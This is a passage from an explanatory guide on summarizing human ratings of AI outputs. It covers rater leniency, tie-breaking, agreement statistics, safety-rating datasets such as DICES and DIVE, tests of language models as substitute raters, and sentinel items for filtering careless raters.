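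They also tested averaging on ratings of stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They expected larger models to write better stories, and people to write better stories than the smallest model but not the largest. Averages of 1–5 ratings confirmed only two of their five expected results. All five appeared when raters read stories from two sources and estimated how often they would prefer one source to the other. This method also let raters compare the sources directly, so unequal steps between points on the 1–5 scale may explain only part of the difference.

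Ordinal regression doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal. It treats each rating as coming from a continuous sense of quality and estimates from the data the cut-offs that separate a 1 from a 2, a 2 from a 3 and so on. Some versions also adjust for differences between raters. Syiem and Velloso recommend this approach, but they found only 10 uses of it in their sample of 94 papers on human–computer interaction, compared with 71 uses of analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing averages. Its results are harder to explain than a mean. A sensible compromise is to report the mean along with the share of raters who chose each answer, and to use ordinal regression when the ranking depends on the spacing between ratings.

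### Raters who use the scale differently

Some raters are more generous than others. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight vetted Mechanical Turk workers judged whether models' answers about news articles were complete, with five workers per answer. On answers from one model, one worker chose "complete" 69% of the time and another 43%. This wasn't carelessness, since an independent expert agreed with 87% of a sample of the workers' written explanations. Workers often noticed the same flaw but disagreed about how much it mattered.

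Differences in leniency distort mean ratings most when raters see different mixes of outputs. Suppose two models are equally good, and a lenient rater gives both an average of 4 while a strict rater gives both an average of 2. If the lenient rater judges 80% of model X's responses and 20% of model Y's, and the strict rater judges the rest, X averages 3.6 and Y averages 2.4.

Centering removes this gap by subtracting each rater's own average from their ratings. Standardizing goes further and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely their ratings spread:

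z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means the rating was one standard deviation above the rater's average. *ELQA* (2022) used z-scores to compare how three systems and two forum posts answered questions about English, because raters could agree on the ranking but differ in how generously they scored. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also standardized scores and averaged them first across raters and then across passages.

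Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much standardizing helps. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated passages, with three professional translators judging each passage. They then simulated many smaller studies and checked how often a repeat study would agree with every significant difference the original found. Standardizing helped only modestly when the work was split evenly among raters and the same person judged every system's translation of a document. It helped much more when some raters did most of the work or saw more of some systems than others.

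Another approach is to have one person rate all the systems' outputs for the same document, so that a strict rater lowers every system's score equally. For English–German translation, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would agree, compared with assigning outputs without such a rule. For English–Chinese, standardizing the scores afterward could work as well as grouping the outputs this way. Grouping is easy to arrange for most model comparisons. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend it, but they recommend standardizing only weakly.

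Standardizing also erases information. Each rater's average becomes zero, so the scores no longer show whether the responses were good or bad overall. If the lenient rater in the example had judged only X and the strict rater only Y, both models would average zero however different they were. Dividing by the spread inflates small differences from a rater who uses only 3s and 4s, and it's impossible for a rater who always gives the same score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that standardizing also doesn't make unequal steps on the scale equal.

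Subtracting a rater's strictness is also wrong for some questions. If a study is meant to find out how many people would find a response offensive, a strict rater's low threshold is part of what it is measuring.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried a different correction, using a language model to convert each rating and the worker's explanation into a score from 0 to 100. On questions where workers had found something missing, this raised the correlation between pairs of workers by an average of 0.2. Some of the added agreement may come from the model's own assessment of the answers, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the new scores are closer to what the workers meant.

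### Outliers

With only a few raters, one extreme rating can change the mean a lot. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 have a mean of 4.2 and a median of 5. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging, is also 5.

Whether ignoring the rating of 1 is an improvement depends on why the rater gave it. The rater may have made a slip, or may have been the only one to notice that the response recommends a dangerous dose. It is safer to look at items with extreme ratings before choosing a rule that ignores those ratings.

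Methods that resist outliers also have drawbacks. If the raters' errors follow a bell curve, the median of five ratings is about as precise as the mean of three and a half. On yes/no questions, trimming pulls the result toward the majority vote. For example, dropping the highest and lowest of five ratings turns two flags out of five (40%) into one out of three (33%). With an odd number of raters, a response's median is at least 4 exactly when a majority rated it 4 or higher, so the share of responses with a median of at least 4 changes with K just as a majority rate does.

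### Ties and many categories

How a researcher settles ties can change a majority vote's score by several percentage points. In *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, Qing, Endriss and colleagues reanalyzed the 800 sentence pairs for which Snow and colleagues had collected ten ratings each. The vote tied on 65 pairs. Qing and colleagues left these undecided and counted them as failures to match the expert label, so the vote scored 85.6%. Snow and colleagues broke ties at random and reported 89.7%. Random choices would get about half of the 65 right, which accounts for the 4.1-point difference.

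A fixed rule for breaking ties can add a bias that readers won't notice. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines labels from eleven language models and breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the labels. A tie between "safe" and "unsafe" therefore counts as "safe", but a tie between "safe" and "harmful" counts as "harmful". If 8% of the items tied, renaming "unsafe" to "harmful" would raise the reported rate of harm by 8 percentage points.

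DeepMind counted ties as "no" for GopherCite, which is cautious but makes the pass rate sensitive to lost ratings. If 60% of potential raters would approve a response, it passes 65% of the time with three raters, 48% with four and 68% with five. So if screening leaves some items with four ratings and others with five, the pass rate depends partly on who failed the screening. Giving ties half credit avoids this bias and, unlike breaking them at random, gives the same result every time. For a reference label, it is better to ask another rater or leave the item undecided.

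With more than two categories, the plurality answer can fall well short of a majority. Suppose five raters look for errors in a response. Two choose "no error", and the other three choose "false fact", "invented source" and "wrong arithmetic". The plurality answer is "no error", although three of the five raters found an error. The researcher can avoid this by asking first whether there is any error and then what kind, or by reporting the share of raters who chose each category. Averaging code numbers for unordered categories gives a meaningless result.

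A plurality vote also ignores the order of the scale. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 have a mode of 1, although most raters gave 3 or more. The median, which is 3, suits an ordered scale better when the researcher doesn't want to assume that its points are equally spaced.

### Carrying uncertainty into a model's score

A confidence interval around a majority rate can be narrow and still mislead. In the example where every rating has a 40% chance of being a flag, a study of 1,000 responses with five raters each would find a majority rate of about 32%, with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 35%. This is a correct estimate of how often a majority of five such raters would flag a response. But the interval contains neither 40%, the share of individual ratings that were flags, nor 0%, the share of responses that most potential raters would flag. Adding more responses would only narrow the interval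 around 32%.

Voted reference labels also hide uncertainty. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share p of experts supports the voted label, another expert with similar habits should match it with probability p. On items where experts split 3–2, that expert would score about 60% and someone flipping a coin would score 50%, so a benchmark full of such items would barely distinguish experts from novices.

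They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the label 95% of the time where the original five had been unanimous, and 63% of the time where they had split 3–2. The radiologists and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, were also scored on spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, using F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that were real. The radiologists beat both models by more than 22 points on the unanimous cases. On the 3–2 cases, the models did slightly better, though not clearly so. A single score for all the cases would have hidden this difference between unanimous and split cases.

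Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for each level of agreement. These are easy to report and more informative than one overall score, provided each level has enough items. A model can still exceed the predicted 60%, because one that always gives the answer most experts would choose can match voted labels more often than a typical expert does.

A fuller solution is to give each item partial credit. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, estimate the probability of each possible quality level from an item's ratings and from how reliable each rater seems to be. The item's credit is

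credit = Σ P(level c) × v(c), summed over all levels c

where v(c) is the value of a level, such as 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. For a yes/no example, suppose three independent raters are each right 80% of the time and half of all responses are correct. If all three call a response correct, the probability that it is correct is 98.5%. If two do and one doesn't, it is 80%. The majority vote would give both responses a full point.

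A model's score is then its average credit, and resampling the items 1,000 times gives a confidence interval. Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether models kept their ranking when some raters were left out. MT-Bench compares responses from six models, and its raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of items. On that dataset, partial credit gave the most stable ranking and majority vote the least. On a dataset with two systems and 78.4% unanimity, the methods gave identical rankings. On a small medical dataset, majority vote was slightly more stable. A majority vote is often good enough for ranking, particularly when raters mostly agree.

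In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) instead generated many plausible versions of the labels for skin conditions that several doctors had diagnosed. They scored a model against each version and averaged the results. Treating one combined diagnosis as certain had made the model look better than it was, and performance could change by several percentage points.

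*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation with an error in the opposite direction. The paper covers questions with more than one acceptable answer, such as whether it is derogatory to call someone a "Cheesehead". An American may take it as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch person may know it as a wartime slur. A single reference label marks one of these readings wrong, so models score too low.

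The two findings are compatible. A patient has a condition whether or not doctors agree on it, so a model can get credit for matching a mistaken label. When a question has two acceptable answers, the only possible scoring error is to deny a model credit it deserves. In that case, Guerdan and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If a model matches 80% of the labels and 15% of the items have more than one acceptable answer, its true score is between 80% and 95%, assuming the labels are all acceptable. Identifying which items are ambiguous would narrow the range.

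A score's standard error should also account for the choice of raters. If the same five people judge 1,000 responses and flag 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of them, the mean is 40%. Accounting only for the choice of responses gives a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points. The differences between these five people imply a standard error of about 7 points for the population they came from. A researcher can allow for both by repeatedly resampling both raters and items and recalculating the score each time. The method of Bonagiri and colleagues resamples only items, so its intervals are too narrow for conclusions about a wider population of raters. When the same people judge two models, much of the uncertainty about raters cancels out of the difference between the models' scores.

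An accurate average doesn't make the individual labels reliable either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared majority votes by experts and by crowd workers on pairs of model responses. The two groups chose opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven, but ranked the six models identically. Either group's votes could therefore be used to choose a model, but not to determine the right winner of each pair.

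### Matching the summary to the question

"Is this response factually wrong?" has one correct answer, so a majority vote is reasonable if most raters can find it. The share of votes should appear beside the verdict, because a 3–2 result is a reason to check the facts.

The mean estimates the share of people who would object to a response, for any number of raters K. If 40% of people objected, a majority vote would report no objection. The mean is also the natural choice for estimating how often raters object to a model's responses.

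A majority vote of three or five raters can badly misestimate how many responses most people would object to. In the example with a 40% chance of a flag, the right answer is none, but a majority vote with five raters per response would flag 32% of them. A good estimate needs many raters per response, or a statistical model of how the share of objections varies between responses.

To find out what a typical person would say on an ordered scale, a researcher should use the median. To find out which model gets better ratings overall, it is usually best to compare means, with the same raters judging both models. If a response could seriously upset even a small group, the researcher should also report the share of raters who gave it the worst rating, because both a median and a majority vote can hide it.

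## When raters disagree, is someone wrong?

When two people rate the same response differently, one of them may have made a mistake. But they may also have interpreted the instructions or an ambiguous item differently, or they may hold different views. Researchers who treat every disagreement as an error will discard real opinions, but they will keep mistakes if they treat them all as differences of opinion.

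### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater misses the word "not" in a response about mixing two medicines and marks it unsafe | The rater gives a different answer when the same item comes up again |
| Unclear instructions | A response covers half of the user's question, and the instructions don't say whether that counts as an answer | Raters agree once the researcher adds a rule, or change their answers when the researcher rewords the question |
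| Ambiguous item | A user asks how to get to Cambridge, and the response gives directions to the one in England | Even trained raters disagree about this item, but they agree once they know which city the user meant |
| Difference of judgment | A response to a grieving user includes a gentle joke | Raters understand the item in the same way and repeat their answers later, but still disagree |

Repeating items is the most direct check for slips. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and no rater changed a score by more than one point. Different raters agreed less well, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. This suggests that slips caused little of the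 disagreement about meaning, but the comparison is loose because alpha can be low even when raters usually differ by only one point.

Raters sometimes change an answer without having made a mistake. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The changes followed a pattern, with similar sequences of labels starting one step apart. The study had only one reader, but it shows that a careful person can hesitate between two defensible answers.

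Rewording the instructions can show whether they contribute to disagreement. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten freelancers rated 650 items under differently worded instructions. The rewording lowered agreement by about 0.07 on kappa, a statistic explained below. An earlier study it cites found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters confirmed that both versions described the same task.

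Raters can also disagree because they haven't been given rules for classifying responses. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) reports that people classifying responses from one of Meta's Llama 2 models disagreed on about 8% of them before the researchers wrote guidelines, and on about 3% afterward. Practice may explain part of the improvement. In 93 cases, the raters disagreed about whether a response was a partial answer or a failure to answer.

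*Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies why raters preferred different model responses. Some prompts had two valid interpretations, and some raters liked a different style. Others disagreed about whether the model should have refused. Raters also disagreed about responses with errors, because some missed the error or thought it mattered less. Showing them the error would help to tell these two causes apart, since someone who had missed it may change their answer.

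Patterns by group are useful but indirect evidence. Random mistakes wouldn't make older raters consistently stricter than younger ones, but they might be stricter if the two groups read the instructions differently. The lack of a group pattern proves little, because people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can have different opinions.

### What agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement looks impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of 1,000 responses as harmful and give the same answer on 92%:

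| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A doesn't flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If both had flagged 5% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of responses. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

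As with alpha, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is low because nearly all the agreement is on responses that neither rater flagged. Of the 50 responses that A flagged, B flagged only 10. If each rater had flagged half the responses and they had still agreed on 92%, kappa would have been 0.84.

Kappa can fall as harmful responses become rarer, even if the raters stay equally accurate. Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of responses however common harmful ones are, but kappa is 0.64 if half of the responses are harmful, 0.25 if 5% are, and 0.07 if 1% are.

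In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of AI-written stories, raw agreement ranged from 67% to 97% depending on the question, but kappa was low. The paper attributes the low kappa to one answer being much more common than the other, a problem that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990.

A low kappa can reflect a real weakness in the ratings, not just a quirk of the formula. In the example with 1% harmful responses, only about 8% of a rater's flags are correct, so a single flag is weak evidence. But kappas aren't comparable between a dataset full of harmful responses and one where harm is rare. It helps to also report agreement separately for each answer. In the table above, agreement is 2 × 10 / (50 + 50) = 20% on flags and 96% on "no flag".

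Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same item differ, and the expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. In the example, the observed disagreement is 8% and the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so alpha is also 0.16. On an ordered scale, alpha can count a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

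In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and alpha when some ratings are missing. Fleiss' kappa also works when different people rate different items, as long as every item has the same number of ratings.

Low agreement means that one person's rating is a poor guide to another's. It doesn't explain why the raters differ, and the average of many ratings can still be precise.

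High agreement can be misleading too. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television shows by violence and focused on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The instructions produced consistent ratings but didn't capture what viewers mean by violence.

### One correct label or a distribution?

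The case for a single label is clearest when the question has a factual answer. Kraus and Kroll give the example of counting how often a name appears in a document, where if two raters get different numbers, at least one has made a mistake. A single label also makes sense when raters apply a written policy, because the policy's owner can decide disputed cases. Some uses also need one answer, such as whether a chatbot should show a reply or block it.

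The case for keeping the distribution of ratings is strongest when raters have to draw on their own experience, such as when they judge whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll argue that such items have no single correct label, so the range of answers is part of the result. They don't consider every answer equally valid, though, because raters can also slip or misunderstand the task when it is subjective. They suggest a small pilot to find out whether clearer instructions would settle the disagreements.

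The two sides mostly differ over how much raters would still disagree if they all read carefully and understood the question in the same way. A single label loses little if they would then agree, but otherwise choosing a label means choosing whose view counts. A company may have good reasons to make that choice, but it should call the result a policy decision, not a measurement of what people think.

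A distribution of five ratings gives only a rough picture of opinion about one item. The share of raters who call a response offensive has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points with five raters, and up to 5 points with 100.

### What happens with more than 100 raters per item?

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more ratings per item than usual. One part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters, who were in the US, judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers counted that rater's verdict as "unsafe".

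The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast answers, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Other researchers have since used these ratings to simulate smaller studies.

A trust-and-safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the labels. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%.

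The crowd didn't necessarily miss the harm in 30% of the conversations. The experts also write the guidelines for such work, so they may have applied a stricter standard. The majority vote leaves out the minority of raters who agreed with the expert. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater errors and poor task design.

The researchers also compared agreement within ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed most as measured by a statistic that corrects for chance, but White raters agreed most as measured by the share who chose the most common answer. Both can be true if White raters gave one answer more often, because that raises the agreement expected by chance.

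Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, calculated alpha for all 123 raters and for 13 groups by age, education, gender and ethnicity. It was 0.20 overall and between 0.14 and 0.25 within the groups. Because people agreed little better within their own group, if at all, these broad demographic categories don't explain most of the disagreement.

An alpha of 0.20 is low, but if it is roughly the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97 for the mean of 123 people's ratings, so a repeat study with similar people would rank the conversations in almost the same order.

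Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did a similar study of AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images twice on a five-point scale, for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

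Overall agreement was 0.24. The researchers had favored images that divided earlier raters, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

The average differences between groups were small. If a random woman and a random man rated the same image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score for personal harm was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. All three differences shrank when raters judged how harmful others would find the image.

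Rastogi and colleagues found clearer group differences when they combined demographic categories, such as race and generation. They divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, about 1.3 for Black millennials and about 1.4 for Black members of Generation Z. These were the only groups whose ratios remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

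Small average differences between groups can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated pairs of panels, one with five raters from a single group and the other with five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would have passed.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared their raters with five people trained in a safety policy. A majority of these policy raters judged only 24% of the images unsafe, and missed many images in the bias category that the diverse raters found harmful. But the way the researchers chose the images exaggerates this gap. Each image had originally been submitted as unsafe. The researchers counted that submission as a sixth vote and gave priority to images with a 3–3 split. On those images, only two of the five policy raters had chosen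 "unsafe", so their majority vote was always "safe".

### Does sampling labels train better classifiers?

Disagreement also matters when researchers use ratings to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Suppose 1,000 similar comments each have a 70% probability of being toxic. If researchers give each comment its most probable label, they mark all 1,000 as toxic. If they sample labels by probability, they mark about 700 as toxic and the rest as harmless. They can also train the classifier on each comment as 70% toxic and 30% harmless.

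*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) argues that sampling labels according to their probabilities is far better than taking the most probable label, which hides uncertainty, and that using the probabilities directly is better still. If comments of a certain kind have about a 70% chance of being toxic, a classifier trained on the most probable label learns that they are always toxic, while one trained by either of the other methods learns that about 70% are.

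They tested this on artificial data. In each of 32 trials, they generated 1,024 items with 32 features and calculated each item's probability of belonging to a category with a known formula. They then trained models on different versions of the labels and measured how far each model's coefficients, the weights it gives to the features, were from the true ones. Models trained directly on the probabilities came closest, followed by models trained on labels sampled from those probabilities. Models trained on the most probable label were furthest off.

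The researchers ran this test under favorable conditions. They used the true probabilities, whereas a real project has to estimate them from a few ratings. If most raters share a misconception, the estimates will be wrong and sampling from them won't help. The classifiers also used the same kind of formula that had generated the data, which is unlikely with real text.

More importantly, the test measured errors in the coefficients, not how often the classifier was right. Tripling every coefficient makes a classifier far too confident but doesn't change any yes/no answers at a 50% cutoff. In this artificial setup, the most probable label was also always on the correct side of that cutoff, while sampling put some items on the wrong side. Taking the most probable label could therefore have produced the more accurate yes/no classifier.

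The argument is convincing for a model that should report probabilities, such as the chance that people will find a comment toxic. The experiment doesn't settle the question for yes/no accuracy. Training on the probabilities is the better choice whenever the software allows it, because it avoids the random errors that sampling adds.

### Can a language model replace one of the raters?

Individual ratings also make it possible to test whether a language model is a good substitute for a human rater. A simple accuracy score is hard to interpret, because people don't always match the majority label either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human rater instead. The test works as follows:

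1. At least three people and the model rate the same sample of items, typically 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one person, say Ana, and checks how well her answer to each item matches the answers of the remaining people. The model's answer gets the same check.
3. The researcher counts how often the model matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and how often Ana matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
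4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is higher than Ana's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of using a model, and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as Ana on 85 of 100 items, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 80. With a margin of 0.1, the model wins clearly (p ≈ 0.007). Without a margin, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). If the two figures were reversed and Ana were an expert, the model would still win because the margin for experts is larger. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its cost, though it may be somewhat worse than a person.

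Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority label on 68% of items, but passed on a word-association task where it matched only 38%. The word task had 16 possible answers, and two people agreed only 33% of the time, so 38% was a respectable score. MT-Bench had only about two ratings per item, which usually left just one person to compare with.

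Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape. These models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of the need to test each question separately than of what current models can do.

The test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare on crowd platforms. Omar and colleagues therefore developed the AltRA-Test, which needs only three or more human ratings per item and doesn't need to know who gave them. It repeats the following steps many times:

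1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human ratings for each.
2. Make a copy of each panel of three in which the model's rating replaces one of the human ratings.
3. Calculate alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Check whether alpha fell by less than the margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha).

The model passes if the drop stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56.

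Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the more accurate models.

They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably a little too high, because the best of several results is partly due to luck. On an image dataset with known correct answers, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

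Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree. If a model answers at random, two of the three pairs of ratings in each mixed panel lose any agreement beyond chance, so alpha falls by about two thirds. A human alpha of 0.60 would fall to 0.20, a drop far outside the margin of 0.04. But a human alpha of 0.06 would fall to 0.02, a drop well within the margin of 0.094. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

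A model can also match raters as a whole without matching every demographic group. On DICES-350, four models passed when the panels came from all raters, but only Google's Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of the 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. This is weak evidence that Gemma represents everyone better, because the failures were narrow and agreement in several groups was below the recommended 0.2.

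Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human raters. Both also evaluate the model as a replacement for one rater while the others remain human, so passing doesn't justify replacing the whole panel.

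## How do sentinel items find careless raters?

A sentinel item has an answer that the researcher knows and that any attentive rater should give. A rater who misses several of them probably isn't reading the items or hasn't understood the task, so the researcher can remove that person's ratings without settling real disputes about the other items. Disagreement alone can't identify a careless rater, because someone with an unusual opinion also disagrees with everyone else.

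### From the answer key to the replacement ratings

The whole process usually has five steps:

1. The researcher picks or writes items with clear answers and records those answers before the job starts.
2. The platform mixes them in with the ordinary items so that raters can't tell which ones count.
3. The researcher sets a pass mark, such as eight right out of ten.
4. Raters who fall below it get more training or lose access to the job.
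5. The researcher discards the ratings of those who were removed and has other people rate the same items.

Without the last step, some items would end up with fewer ratings than others, which changes how often a majority flags them.

Appen, a company that supplies data for AI, automates most of this for its clients. Its *Quality Management* describes an entry quiz made up entirely of sentinels. Raters who pass then work through pages of five to ten items, with one sentinel hidden on each page. If a rater's accuracy ever falls below the client's minimum, the platform removes the rater, discards their ratings and collects new ones from a rater who has stayed above the minimum.

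The number of sentinels also limits how many items one person can rate, because a rater who has seen them all can't continue. With 40 sentinels left after the quiz and nine ordinary items for each, each person can rate at most 360 ordinary items. This limit slows a job but stops a few fast raters from supplying most of the data.

Giving raters more guidance is sometimes better than removing them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences between model responses and mostly gave struggling raters more guidance, though it still removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and anyone who failed two or more had to leave. Guidance can help a rater who has misunderstood the question but is less likely to help one who isn't reading, so it matters whether a sentinel detects misunderstanding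 or inattention.

### What each kind of sentinel tests

| Kind | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | A clear photo of a chair, with the question "Is this a chair?" | Understanding and attention |
| Mismatch | A text shown with a list of facts from a different text | Whether the rater compares the two |
| Instruction | A response that includes the words "choose the second option" | Whether the rater reads the text |
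| Repeat | The same item shown twice, some distance apart | Consistency |

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used several kinds of sentinel items together in *ImageNet-D*, a benchmark of 4,835 AI-generated pictures that show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. Ten Mechanical Turk workers checked each picture's reference label by answering yes or no to whether they could recognize the named object and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. The workers first practiced on two examples with the answers revealed.

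Each task had up to 20 pictures, including one positive sentinel, one negative sentinel and two consistency sentinels. The positive sentinel clearly showed the named object, while the negative one showed something else, such as a ladle when the question was about a chair. Consistency sentinels appeared twice and should have received the same answer both times. Zhang and colleagues took failing the positive sentinel as a sign that the worker might not understand the category, and failing the negative one as a sign that they weren't answering seriously. They discarded the responses of workers who failed any check.

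This mixture catches habits that one kind of sentinel would miss. A worker who always says yes passes the positive and consistency checks but fails the negative one, and a worker who always says no fails the positive one. If each check is a single yes/no question, someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four of them.

Requiring a perfect score can also remove careful people. If they make independent mistakes on 5% of their answers, they answer a repeated item consistently 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, and 74% of them pass all four checks. The actual pass rate for careful people in ImageNet-D was probably higher, because the positive sentinels were pictures that several image-recognition models had classified correctly.

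*Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues, 2023) used mismatch sentinels when evaluating data for SynthIE, a set of models that extract facts from text. Workers read a text next to a list of facts, such as who made a phone and which operating system it runs, and marked the facts that the text expressed. In one or two of every ten items, the list came from a different text, so the right answer was to mark nothing.

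Software can produce thousands of these sentinels by shuffling existing data. They catch people who tick boxes without comparing the facts with the text. But a worker who never ticks anything passes all of them, so a job like this also needs sentinels with facts that the text does express.

Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *RoFT*, used instructions instead. RoFT is a website where people read a passage one sentence at a time and try to spot where a language model took over from a human writer. The researchers paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to judge ten passages each. In 10% of the passages, the text included an instruction to choose "human-written" at every step. About 25% of the workers failed this check, and removing their work cut the data from 3,244 judgments to 1,848.

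Filtering hardly changed how often two workers picked the same sentence (18.3% before, 18.6% after). Following an instruction shows that a worker read the text, but not that they can do the task. This task was hard even for people who were paying attention, and the workers who passed found the exact sentence only 15.8% of the time.

An instruction works even when the ordinary items have no right answer, such as when raters choose the funnier of two jokes. It can also require more than choosing a named option. *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of AI-generated dialogues about violence against women and girls, told raters to find a quoted line in the dialogue and tick the box beside it, because someone who clicks at random is unlikely to tick the right one.

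### Choosing the pass mark

Careful raters sometimes slip, and careless ones sometimes guess right, so every pass mark makes some mistakes. Suppose the sentinels are yes/no questions, careful raters get each one right 95% of the time, and careless raters guess. If everyone must get four out of four right, 0.95⁴ = 81% of careful raters pass, and so do 0.5⁴ = 6% of careless ones. For a pass mark of eight out of ten, the probability of passing is

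P(pass) = Σ C(10, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(10 − i), summed from i = 8 to 10

where p is the rater's accuracy and i is the number of right answers. This gives 99% for careful raters and 5% for careless ones.

How many careless raters remain also depends on how many there were at the start. If c is their original share, f is the probability that a careless rater passes and g is the probability that a careful one does, then

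careless share after filtering = c × f / (c × f + (1 − c) × g)

If 20% of raters are careless at the start, the results are:

| Pass mark | Careful raters who pass | Careless raters who pass | Careless share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
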